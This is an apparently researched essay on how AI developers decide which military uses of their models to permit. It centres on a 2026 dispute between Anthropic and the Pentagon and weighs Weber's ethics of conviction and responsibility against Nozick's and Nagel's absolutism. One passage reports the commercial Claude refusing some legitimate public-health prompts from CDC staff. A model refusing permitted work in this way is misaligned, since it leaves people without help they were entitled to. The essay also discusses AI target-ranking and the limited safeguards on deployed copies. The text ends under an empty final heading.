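# Conviction and Responsibility in AI Developers' Decisions on Military Use

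## What developers decide about military use, and the 2026 dispute

AI developers train general-purpose models and set the terms on which others use them. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have all signed contracts with the US military, and each has had to decide which military uses of its models to permit. The decision is harder than it would be for a maker of trucks or radar sets because a language model has no single purpose. It can read, summarise and write, and with access to software tools it can carry out tasks with little supervision, so the same model can draft a procurement report and sort intercepted messages. The developer usually has to set its terms before it knows which of these uses the customer will want.

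A developer can draw red lines, meaning uses it refuses to permit whatever the expected benefit, or it can weigh outcomes, comparing the likely results of permitting each use with those of refusing it. The difference attracted little public attention until February 2026, when the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) gave Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, three days to drop its last two red lines.

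### The range of military uses

Most military users of AI probably use it for office work. On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access to commercial models, beginning with Google's Gemini. Arroyo (2025), in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*, described the intended tasks as writing documents and doing research, with clearance for sensitive but unclassified material. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, reported that about 1.5 million Pentagon workers were using it by June 2026. In September, Graham (2026) reported a higher figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, refers to the "boring applications" of language models in Scientific American's *How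 Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* (2026).

The abilities that make models useful for boring applications also make them useful for others. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, asked Microsoft's Copilot for ideas about military uses, assessed the answers critically, and examined which of the applications an army could build on Microsoft's ordinary cloud services. They concluded that summarising and generating text directly support many of these applications. An officer who has a model condense fifty maintenance reports can also have it condense fifty reports on a foreign army, which is already intelligence analysis.

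Claude has been available for work of this kind on secret networks since late 2024, through a platform run by the defence software company Palantir. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the Pentagon's uses of the model. Cyber operations can mean defending one's own networks or breaking into someone else's. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes decision-support systems for planning, which draft "courses of action", the alternative plans from which a commander chooses, and advise commanders under pressure. Much of this happens inside larger data platforms. One of them, the Maven Smart System, has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis tools, the Pentagon's AI chief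 told Croxton (2026) in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*.

There is no agreed point at which analysis becomes targeting. Peter Asaro, co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, gave Scientific American the example of Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems that, according to press reports, use AI to generate enormous target lists. A human operator approves the targets before any strike, so neither system is a fully autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets with no human decision. (Court papers in the Anthropic case call the use of such weapons "lethal autonomous warfare".) But the software has still chosen the targets, and Asaro treats how carefully the operator checks each name as a separate question.

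The Pentagon itself draws no sharp boundary between general and combat uses of AI. The AI strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January lists seven leading projects together. One, GenAI.mil, aims to give three million civilian and military staff access to AI models. Another, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn intelligence "into weapons in hours not years". A third, Agent Network, covers battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

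### Four means of limiting use

The simplest way for a developer to limit military use is a usage policy, a list of forbidden uses that customers accept along with the product. Anthropic's public policy prohibits the design or use of weapons, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations, among other things. Nossel notes in *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality* that the policy makes one narrow exception, allowing selected government bodies to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence.

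A contract clause similarly governs how a single customer may use a model. The developer and customer negotiate it, and it can be stricter or looser than the developer's general policy. The "any lawful use" clause at the centre of the 2026 dispute removes all of the developer's own limits and lets the military use the model for anything the law allows. Policies and clauses are both promises, so a developer can sue or stop supplying a customer who breaks one, but only if it finds out.

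A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests without having to find out how customers use it, and the training applies on any network where the model runs. The drawback is that the model may also refuse legitimate requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its staff's prompts, presumably because a legitimate question about a disease can look much like a dangerous one. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work.

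The last means is monitoring software, which examines requests as they arrive, flags suspicious ones to the developer and sometimes blocks them. It catches misuse that training fails to prevent, but only if the customer lets the developer monitor its requests, and a military with classified networks has obvious reasons not to.

All of these existed on Claude Gov, the version that Anthropic built for national-security customers and that the Pentagon began using in March 2025, but in much weaker forms than on the commercial product. The best evidence is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August in one of the lawsuits that followed the dispute. The court ruled largely for Anthropic, which is a reason for caution about the order's tone, but the government did not contest the facts it set out about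 the technical arrangements.

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon had fewer restrictions than its public one. By January 2026 it permitted foreign-intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called the policy a purely contractual limit, so on Claude Gov the usage policy and the contract clause had much the same effect. The court also found that Anthropic could not enforce the policy technically or see directly how the Pentagon was using the model. The only monitoring was a safeguard that recorded a risk score for each prompt, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores.

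The government model's training is harder to determine. The court mentions that Claude Gov has some of the commercial protections. *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic's argument to an appeals court, describes guardrails different from the commercial ones and gives the example of classified documents, which the ordinary model may decline to handle. The company's complaint in the same dispute, as Nossel quotes it, calls the government version "less prone to refuse". That version evidently lacks some of the commercial model's refusals, but the public descriptions give little indication of whether it kept a trained reluctance to run a weapon or to sift through Americans' data.

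Once a copy of Claude was running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic could not access it, alter it or shut it down. The company could only train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon would test before anyone used it. This complicates both sides' arguments. The Pentagon later justified its measures partly by the fear that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation, which the company had no way of doing. But the same arrangement meant that Anthropic's two red lines depended on the Pentagon keeping its word and on whatever training remained in the model. A breach could have gone on for months without the company noticing.

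### From the July 2025 agreement to the designation

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to build AI agents for warfighting, intelligence and business systems (CDAO, 2025). Anthropic agreed that over two years it would develop prototypes tuned on Pentagon data and help defence experts anticipate hostile uses of AI.

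The usage restrictions were no obstacle at this stage. The Pentagon's security agency had vetted Anthropic for 18 months and granted it a Top Secret facility clearance with the restrictions in force. In August the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, agreed with Anthropic to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

The disagreement began that autumn, in September by Anthropic's account, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told the company to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause making Claude available to the Pentagon, its contractors and their subcontractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance and that Claude was not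 reliable enough to run weapons by itself. The negotiators exchanged emails and draft clauses from December until early March.

On 3 January 2026, US special forces raided Venezuela and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Claude through Palantir. According to Scientific American, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether this was true, and the question caused alarm at the Pentagon. Anthropic denied that it had meant to express disapproval of any operation. The court record describes what appears to be the same episode as a remark by an unnamed executive to a software vendor, and the Pentagon later cited that remark as a reason for distrust. Neither side disputes that Amodei assured the Pentagon, before it acted against the company, that Anthropic had no objection to the use. A supplier that cannot see how a customer uses its product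 has to ask, and in this case asking damaged Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon.

Six days after the raid, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed the AI strategy memorandum. He wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and he gave his acquisition chief 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also told commanders to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't fully do what people intend. The memorandum turned a demand made in negotiations with one supplier into a rule for the whole industry. Scientific American reported that by February OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to loosen their safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems.

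Both sides meanwhile argued in public. Amodei published a long essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies, and Hegseth said that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". An unnamed senior official told the news site Axios that Anthropic would "pay a price".

Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. The only detailed account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, but the government has not disputed it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He added that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns or would ever hold a veto over it. He said that if Anthropic did not agree to "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier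 endangers national security, and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. He warned that the government might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets it compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

Amodei refused on 26 February. His statement conceded that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions and may choose its own contractors, and it said Anthropic would help move the work to another supplier if necessary. On the two restrictions, he wrote that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He also remarked that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. The district court made the same observation in August. Both could still serve as threats, however, because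 each attached a heavy penalty to the same refusal and the Pentagon needed to carry out only one.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon that relied on it. He accused the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the military and threatened civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He wrote that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company, though it would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months.

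The formal paperwork followed on 2 March, when Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, completed a four-page memorandum arguing that the risk had grown as the talks went on. His reasons were that Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, sought an approval role in operational decisions, turned hostile in the press and questioned the use of its technology during active operations. The claim about an approval role went back to a December meeting at which, Michael later declared, Anthropic had proposed that officials call it in real time to request an exception to a red line. Anthropic denies that it ever wanted a part in operational decisions. Both accounts may describe the same offer, since a company that allows exceptions on request can think of itself as flexible while its customer sees a supplier whose permission it needs.

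Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day. It rested on two statutes. One lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national-security systems and defines the risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The other, which, according to Anthropic's brief, no administration had publicly used before, covers the Pentagon's information technology more broadly. Neither document went as far as Hegseth's post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the company read the letter as covering only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The district court found the designation under the first statute unlawful in August, but the government won on the other in September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has asked for a rehearing,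 according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Adversarial pressure

In a dispute like this one, the facts change while the developer is deciding, whereas most moral examples treat them as fixed. Adversarial pressure comes from a party that learns how the developer decides and adapts to get its way. If the company gives in whenever refusing would harm it enough, a negotiator has a reason to increase that harm. If the company refuses only the uses it has named, the negotiator has a reason to describe those uses in other terms.

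The Pentagon, as the customer, is the most obvious source of pressure on developers. It could penalize refusal and also dispute what the red lines meant. A senior official told Axios that there was "considerable gray area" around Anthropic's restrictions and that the Pentagon could not work by negotiating individual cases. Asaro offers two readings of this complaint. The more generous is that surveillance is impossible to define once machines do the analysis. The other is that officials want the prohibited uses but would rather not say so. A developer that cannot see into the classified network has little basis for choosing between these readings.

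Rival developers also exert pressure, often without any contact with the company they affect. A competitor that knows what another firm refuses to do can offer exactly that, which is why Hegseth's mention of other vendors mattered. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September 2026 the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. Competition had already weakened commitments unrelated to the Pentagon's demand. Nossel points out that in February Anthropic dropped a set of safety guarantees, explaining that they made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

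Hostile states put pressure on developers in two ways. First, they try to exploit the models directly. In his statement, Amodei describes cyberattacks, sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party, that attempted to abuse Claude, and says that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the party. Second, they give the military customer its best argument. Hegseth's memorandum presents military AI as a race against adversaries, and Graham reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer dismissed calls for a slowdown in AI development as "unilateral disarmament". This argument can work even if an adversary does nothing to the developer, as long as the adversary seems less scrupulous and not far behind.

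A developer deciding which military uses of its models to permit can hold to fixed red lines regardless of the consequences, or it can judge each use by its likely results. The case for either approach looks different once customers, rivals and states begin trying to defeat it. Some would add that elected governments, not companies, should make the decision, and others that a company may sometimes have to cross a line and still be responsible for the wrong. The philosophical part of the problem is much older than AI. In 1919 the German sociologist Max Weber asked whether a politician should act on principle or answer for consequences.

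## Weber's two ethics

Weber (1919) gave his answer at the end of *Politics as Vocation*, a long lecture to students in Munich. Germany had just lost the First World War, the monarchy had collapsed, and revolutionaries were competing with the old parties to replace it. After spending most of the lecture on how modern states and party machines work, Weber turned to the pacifists and revolutionaries of the day, who defended their conduct by pointing to their noble intentions. He replied that their opponents were just as sincere, and that he wanted to talk about means.

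### The argument of the lecture

Weber defined the state by the means it uses, because states have pursued almost every imaginable goal. For Weber, a state is a community that successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory, and politics is the effort to share that power or influence its distribution. Anyone who enters politics therefore takes part in violence, even if only indirectly. Weber doubted that one set of moral rules could cover both this activity and a person's dealings with a spouse, a greengrocer or a business competitor.

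Weber took the Sermon on the Mount as the purest example of a morality that ignores consequences. Its commands are unconditional, and he insisted that people cannot obey them only when it suits them. Someone who turns the other cheek does not ask who is striking or by what right. Weber thought a saint could live this way with dignity, but a politician who did so would let violent people win and be responsible for their victory. He made a similar point about honesty. After the First World War, some Germans published official documents that blamed their own country, on the principle that one must always tell the truth. Weber thought these one-sided publications stirred up passions and obscured the truth, which only a thorough inquiry by neutral investigators could have brought out.

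From these cases he drew a contrast between two ways of acting morally. A person who follows the ethic of conviction does what principle requires and leaves the outcome to God or the world. A person who follows the ethic of responsibility has to answer for the foreseeable results of the action. (Hans Gerth and C. Wright Mills, who made the standard English translation, wrote "ethic of ultimate ends" for the ethic of conviction. The phrase is a little misleading, because Weber's believer cares more about pure intentions than about reaching any end.)

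Weber's main example is a syndicalist, a revolutionary trade unionist who hopes to overthrow capitalism through strikes and other direct action. He would be unmoved by proof that his next action will strengthen the reactionaries, increase the oppression of the workers and delay their rise. If a well-meant action turns out badly, he blames the world, other people's stupidity, or God for making them stupid. He feels responsible only for keeping the flame of protest alive. Someone who follows the ethic of responsibility expects other people to have the usual flaws, so he cannot use those flaws to excuse results that were easy to foresee.

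Weber also raised a problem for both ethics, including the ethic of responsibility, which has seemed the stronger so far. He argued that people often cannot reach good ends without morally dubious or dangerous means, which may have evil side effects, and that no ethic can determine when the end justifies the means and their side effects. He mentioned the revolutionary socialists who, during the war, preferred several more years of fighting followed by a revolution to an immediate peace without one. A forecast of casualties and of the revolution's likely achievements would have helped them understand the choice, but it could not have determined how many deaths a revolution was worth.

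A follower of the ethic of conviction could escape the difficulty by refusing every dangerous means, but Weber observed that few people manage this. Those who have just preached love against violence call for one last violent act that would end all violence, much as German officers had told their men before each offensive that it would be the last.

Weber rejected his colleague F. W. Förster's view that only good comes from good and only evil from evil. He argued that all of history and any honest look at everyday life show the opposite, and he called anyone who cannot see this "a political infant". A leader also needs followers, who want rewards such as revenge, power and spoils, and their motives do much to determine what the leader achieves. Good intentions are therefore poor evidence of good results, so politicians have to look at the results themselves and answer for those they could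 foresee.

### "Here I stand"

When Weber introduced the two ethics, he immediately said that conviction is not the same as irresponsibility, nor responsibility the same as unprincipled opportunism. Readers nevertheless often take him to have rejected principle in favour of calculation. He criticised the "power politician", who wants power for its own sake, as harshly as he criticised the revolutionaries. Such a person may produce strong effects, he said, but the work leads nowhere, because a politician needs a cause, and which cause to serve is a matter of faith.

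Near the end, Weber said that nobody can prescribe to another person which of the two ethics to follow, or when. He distrusted the politicians of conviction who had suddenly appeared in large numbers, and guessed that nine out of ten were windbags enjoying romantic sensations. But he found it "immensely moving" when a mature person who feels responsible for consequences reaches a point and says, "Here I stand; I can do no other", the words traditionally attributed to Martin Luther when he refused to recant. Weber added that anyone who is not spiritually dead may reach that point some day. To that extent, he said, the two ethics are "not absolute contrasts but rather supplements", and a person with a true calling for politics needs both.

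Someone who answers for results may still refuse to move, whatever the results. The most natural reading of this refusal is that the person has considered the consequences, including the harm refusing may do, and accepts responsibility for that harm, whereas the syndicalist would disown it. Two people can therefore refuse in almost the same words while following different ethics.

A developer's red line has the same ambiguity. Amodei appealed to conscience when he refused in February, but he also offered to help move the work to another supplier. A company that cared only about its own purity would have had no reason to make that offer. Weber gave no test for when to take a stand, but he warned that vanity tempts public figures to care more about the impression they make than about the outcome. A company's refusal is also publicity, so outsiders learn more from the losses it accepts than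 from its statement.

### Two critics

The philosopher C. A. J. Coady thinks that Weber drew the contrast too starkly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, he points out that people who believe in absolute prohibitions usually hold only a few, such as those against intentionally killing the innocent, rape and, for some, torture. They can weigh consequences on other matters. People who reject absolute prohibitions need not think only about consequences, and even a utilitarian allows no exceptions to the rule of producing the best results. If Coady is right, the Sermon on the Mount is an extreme case, and Weber's objections to it do not apply to ordinary believers in absolute prohibitions.

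Anthropic resembles these ordinary believers much more than Weber's saint. It kept only two prohibitions and permitted offensive cyber operations, which nobody living by the Sermon on the Mount could accept. Still, Coady's correction leaves one of Weber's questions open. Someone who weighs consequences on every other occasion may still deny responsibility for them when keeping one of the few prohibitions leads to disaster.

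Coady also thinks that Weber exaggerated the place of violence in politics, understandably given the times. This objection weakens the case for a separate political morality in matters such as school budgets. It matters much less for military use, although that includes office work at the Pentagon, which is hardly more violent than office work elsewhere. Finally, Coady takes Weber to hold that absolute principles are generally inadequate to politics, whereas Michael Walzer, in his later work on dirty hands, would override them only in extreme emergencies. Weber's "Here I stand" passage fits badly with Coady's reading.

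Satkunanandan (2014), in *Max Weber and the Ethos of Politics beyond Calculation*, disputes the prevailing interpretation of Weber, in which the ideal leader is willing to set morality aside and calculate which means will succeed. She argues that Weber's ideal leader limits the role of calculation, both in judging means and in thinking about what responsibility is. She finds three kinds of irresponsible leader in Weber: the moral absolutist, the power politician, and the bureaucrat, who brings an official's habit of obedience to a leader's job. In her account, all three calculate when they should pay a broader kind of attention to the world. On this reading, an uncompromising moral stand need not be naive or reckless.

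Weber's text gives some support to the charge that the moral absolutist calculates. He calls the believer in conviction a kind of "rationalist" who expects good actions to have good results and cannot cope with a world where they have bad ones. Weber also thought that the final result of political action regularly bears little relation to what the actor intended, which should discourage confident forecasting. Yet nobody can answer for foreseeable results without estimating them, and in a later book Satkunanandan accepts a limited place for calculation in responsible politics.

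Her reading exposes a risk for developers that weigh outcomes. A company can estimate that a military contract's benefits outweigh its harms and conclude that it has done its duty whatever happens next. It then uses the estimate to disclaim responsibility for the results, much as the syndicalist uses his good intentions.

### From politicians to suppliers

What Weber wrote about politicians does not apply directly to an AI developer, which holds no office and commands no soldiers. He said that capitalist enterprises follow "quite different laws" from political administration, and in his account private parties may use force only as far as the state permits.

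Much of Weber's argument still applies to AI developers. He counted as politics any effort to influence the distribution of power among states or among groups within a state, and a company that bargains with a defence ministry over surveillance and autonomous weapons is doing that. Selling a model also has foreseeable results. They depend on what officers and analysts later decide, but the results of a politician's actions also depend on other people, including followers whose motives the politician cannot choose. If responsible people must allow for ordinary human failings, a supplier has no right to assume that its customer will be unusually careful. A developer that calls its model a mere tool and says its use is entirely the customer's affair shifts responsibility for the results to others, as Weber's syndicalist does.

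However, the supplier's share of the responsibility is smaller and harder to measure. The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein, whose work Coady discusses, studied aid agencies in places such as the refugee camps of the Congo, where armed factions exploited the food and medicine. The agencies had to choose between abandoning suffering people and contributing to violence they did not intend. Rubenstein called this "spattered hands" because the agencies' hands were dirtied partly by other people's actions. The term also fits a developer whose ordinary commercial model is used by a militia for planning.

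The comparison with an aid agency suits a defence contract less well. The agency does not want the warring factions to eat its food, whereas a developer that sells analysis to an army intends the army to act on it. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, a 2024 paper, examines what developers of commercial systems owe in design, deployment and monitoring once they accept that parties to a conflict may use their products. It leaves out systems built expressly for security purposes. Claude Gov, a general model adapted for national-security customers, falls somewhere between the two categories.

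Foreseeing results is also difficult. Anthropic could not see into the Pentagon's classified networks, so it could hardly have predicted a particular strike. But predicting a kind of use takes much less information, and Hegseth's January memorandum contained enough. A developer that agrees to supply a model for a network it cannot see into has also chosen to know less about the results, and should answer for that choice.

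Weber's language about the inner life applies least well to companies. He warned that anyone who pursues political goals by violent means endangers "the salvation of the soul". A company has no soul, though its executives and engineers may feel that their own are at risk. They can resign, and a new board can reverse their decisions, so a company's "Here I stand" lasts only as long as the people behind it stay in control.

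### A request to rank targets

Suppose a military customer asks a developer to let its model rank possible strike targets. The model would read satellite images, intercepted messages and intelligence reports, then list the targets in order of importance, with their coordinates. An officer would approve or reject each one.

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic. The Decoder, summarising reports in the Washington Post and the Guardian, described Claude as part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates, ranked them and recommended weapons. Defense One (2026) cautioned against treating Claude as the whole system. Outsiders cannot easily tell which parts of a target list came from the language model.

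Neither of Anthropic's red lines covers the request. It does not involve mass surveillance of Americans, and because an officer approves each strike, the system is not a fully autonomous weapon. Amodei's broader principle, as reported in Scientific American, is to support national defence except in ways that "would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", but people can disagree about whether a ranked target list does that.

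A developer that follows the ethic of conviction would start from its principle, so its decision depends largely on what that principle is. If the principle is to take no part in killing, the developer refuses. It should then also refuse to summarize the intelligence reports that analysts use to build the list, because Weber's absolute ethic cannot be applied selectively. If refusing leaves the army with a worse system that kills more civilians, the developer regrets the deaths but does not hold itself responsible for them.

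A narrower principle, that no machine may decide who dies, is harder to apply. The officer formally makes the decision, but the ranking determines which targets the officer considers first and perhaps which ones nobody considers. The developer therefore has to settle what "decide" means, and this requires considering results, because the answer depends on how officers behave when a machine gives them a list.

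A developer can also grant the request out of conviction. If it believes democracies must have the best weapons, it could agree on principle and blame any massacre on the officer who approved the strike. It would then be as indifferent to results as the pacifist who refuses.

A developer that follows the ethic of responsibility would compare the probable consequences of agreeing to military use with those of refusing. In favour of agreeing, a faster and better-informed army might end a war sooner, lose fewer of its own soldiers and hit fewer wrong buildings. There is evidence for at least the greater speed. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, Maven helped US forces to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what had been possible before.

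The evidence for greater accuracy is much weaker. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after the technology was introduced. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), Shabibi also reported no evidence for advocates' claim that AI had made targeting more accurate. The rise does not prove that AI caused the deaths, since a change in the number or kind of strikes could also raise them, and the systems were much older than today's. But anyone who justifies target ranking by saying it will save civilians needs positive evidence for that claim.

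The developer would also have to consider the officer who checks the list. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Officers may have had longer for each, since many teams can work at once and planners may have examined some targets long before the war, but the figure still shows how little slack a tired officer has. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reported this concern from a September hearing in Washington. Weber's advice to allow for people's average deficiencies applies here, because the human approval that keeps the system from crossing Anthropic's red line may in practice be a glance.

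The Iran war shows that the results are hard to learn even afterwards. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that more than 13,000 targets were struck in the first 38 days. The White House called them all legitimate military targets, while the New York Times and other media reported the destruction of civilian facilities, and critics blamed overreliance on AI. A Tomahawk missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab. Public accounts do not establish whether an AI system proposed that target, and a developer could not find out without access to the classified records.

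Refusing has foreseeable results too. The army would probably turn to another supplier, which might test its model less carefully, and the developer would lose the chance to set conditions. The developer might therefore agree on condition that the army measures the error rate before using the system, gives officers a minimum time for each target and lets outside inspectors examine the mistakes. Each condition would improve the foreseeable results if the army kept to it, but the developer would have to allow for the army breaking it.

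If the customer rejected the conditions, or if tests showed that the model often mistook schools for barracks, a responsible developer might refuse outright. It would know that a rival might then take the contract, and it would count that among the consequences of refusing. Weber set no threshold for when a responsible person should refuse, and he thought that no ethic could supply one.

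## The case for fixed red lines

Weber was moved by the person who finally refuses to go further, but he offered no way of knowing in advance where to stop. Defenders of fixed red lines think people can know this for a few acts. Some argue that these acts are wrong in themselves, so no result could justify them. Others care only about results, and argue that a company gets better results over time by keeping a firm rule than by judging each request. Both groups can draw the same line, but they disagree about what would justify giving it up.

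### Constraints and goals

The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, distinguished two ways of caring about rights. One is to treat respect for rights as a goal and aim for the fewest violations overall. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights", after the theory that people should always do what produces the most good. Suppose a mob enraged by a crime is killing people and burning houses, and the authorities could calm it by punishing someone they know to be innocent. The punishment would violate one person's rights but prevent many other violations, so anyone who aims for the fewest violations has to carry it out.

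Nozick's alternative is the side constraint, a limit on what a person may do in pursuit of any goal. The person rules out every act that breaks a constraint, then chooses among the rest. Punishing the innocent man breaks a constraint, so the authorities must rule it out no matter how many victims the mob would have. They can do everything else in their power to stop the riot.

The difference matters as soon as a developer has rivals. Suppose a company believes that if it refuses to help the military watch Americans, a competitor will do the work with fewer safeguards. If its goal is to keep surveillance to a minimum, it should probably accept the contract and run a milder programme. If it treats helping with mass surveillance as a side constraint, the competitor's plans cannot change its decision. The replacement argument holds that refusing is pointless or harmful because someone less careful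 will supply the same thing, and it has force only against a developer that treats its red line as a goal. (Bernard Williams's chemist, who turns down weapons research that a keener colleague will then take on, faces the same argument.)

Many philosophers find side constraints puzzling. If violating a right is bad, more violations should be worse than fewer, so it seems odd for morality to forbid a violation that would reduce the total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* calls this the paradox of deontology. Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Nozick replied that people live separate lives. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain now for a later benefit that makes up for it. A person whom the authorities sacrifice for others gets nothing back, and society is not a larger being in whom the loss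 and the gain could cancel out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* points out gaps in this reply. A utilitarian does not have to believe in a larger being to think that reducing harm is reasonable whoever bears it, and that a trip to the dentist is simply the case where one person bears all of it. Nozick also set aside the question of whether a constraint may be broken to prevent what he called "catastrophic moral horror". He explains clearly what a red line is but does less to show that anyone must have one.

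The philosopher Thomas Nagel made a related argument in *War and Massacre* (1972), while the United States was bombing villages in Vietnam. He wrote that utilitarians are concerned above all with what will happen, and absolutists with what they are doing. An absolutist must never commit murder but is not required to prevent it by every possible means.

Nagel thought the serious mistake is to consider certain measures at all. Once officials begin calculating whether a massacre would be worth it, they can always find some future benefit to freedom, peace or prosperity that makes the answer yes. The same could happen inside a company. If managers ask each quarter whether revenue, influence and the national interest now justify helping with mass surveillance, eventually these will seem to justify it.

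He also answered the complaint, close to Weber's, that absolutists sacrifice other people to keep their own hands clean. Murder dirties a person's hands only if it is already wrong, so the wish for clean hands cannot be what makes it wrong. And if killing the innocent were justified in some case, the killer would lose no integrity by doing it. Utilitarians also think each person should do what is right, yet they rarely face this complaint.

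Nagel's explanation of the prohibitions is more tentative. He suggested that violence against a person has to be a response to something about that person, such as the threat an armed soldier poses, and that the attacker should be able to offer the victim a justification. A soldier can say to an enemy, "It's either you or me." Nobody could tell the people of Hiroshima that it was necessary to burn them to give their government a reason to surrender. Violence without any such relation to its victim becomes, in his words, "a purely bureaucratic operation". The phrase fits a fully autonomous weapon, since no human being has considered the person it kills, though Nagel was not writing about machines. It also fits much ordinary artillery fire, so anyone who uses Nagel's argument against autonomous weapons needs a further reason for treating software differently.

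These theories are also difficult to apply to a developer. Nagel's prohibitions cover what people deliberately do to others, as distinct from what happens to others as a result. Anthropic does not itself fire weapons or conduct surveillance, so a red line for a supplier needs an additional principle about helping other people do wrong.

In the Catholic University of America's *Autonomous Weapons vs. Moral Agents*, the moral theologian Charles Camosy compared AI developers to a Catholic hospital that dispenses contraceptive pills. He argued that the hospital has a duty to make sure patients use the pills only for approved medical purposes, and that it should refuse a government contract requiring it to prescribe them as birth control. Camosy concluded that producers and distributors keep some responsibility for how others use what they supply. He added that companies are not persons in the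 full moral sense, so this responsibility belongs to the people who run them and work for them. The comparison is imperfect because a hospital knows its patients, whereas Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. It is therefore harder for a developer to check on its customer, which strengthens the case for settling the terms beforehand.

### The rule-based defence

Someone who cares only about results can also favour red lines, a defence Nagel mentioned before setting it aside. An exception that looks justified in one conflict may set a precedent with disastrous effects later. A country that never went to war might even do less harm over the long run than one that weighed each war separately, although refusing to fight would sometimes have the worse result.

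A hypothetical example shows how a fixed rule can work better than case-by-case judgement. Suppose a customer asks a developer for 100 exceptions to a red line, of which five would do good and 95 would do harm. The developer judges each request and approves all five good ones, but also approves ten harmful ones by mistake. If each good approval prevents as much harm as each mistake causes, the mistakes cause twice as much harm as the good approvals prevent, so refusing every request would have been better. The same is true whenever the developer wrongly approves more than five of the 95 harmful requests, an error rate of only about 5%.

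An AI developer would probably make many errors in deciding when to grant exceptions to a red line. The customer writes the request, holds the classified evidence and can describe the need as urgent. The developer has money at stake, and it may never learn whether an exception it granted did any good, so it has little chance to improve its judgment. A known rule also lets engineers tell when managers have broken it, and lets customers who need the forbidden use find another supplier before they depend on the model.

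But if each of the five good exceptions prevented ten times as much harm as each mistake caused, judging case by case would come out 40 units ahead. The rule-based defence therefore depends on an estimate that rare emergencies either do not arise or are too hard to recognise. If that estimate turned out wrong, a developer that drew its red line for this reason ought to change it, though a follower of Nozick would keep it.

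### Refusing everything and refusing a few things

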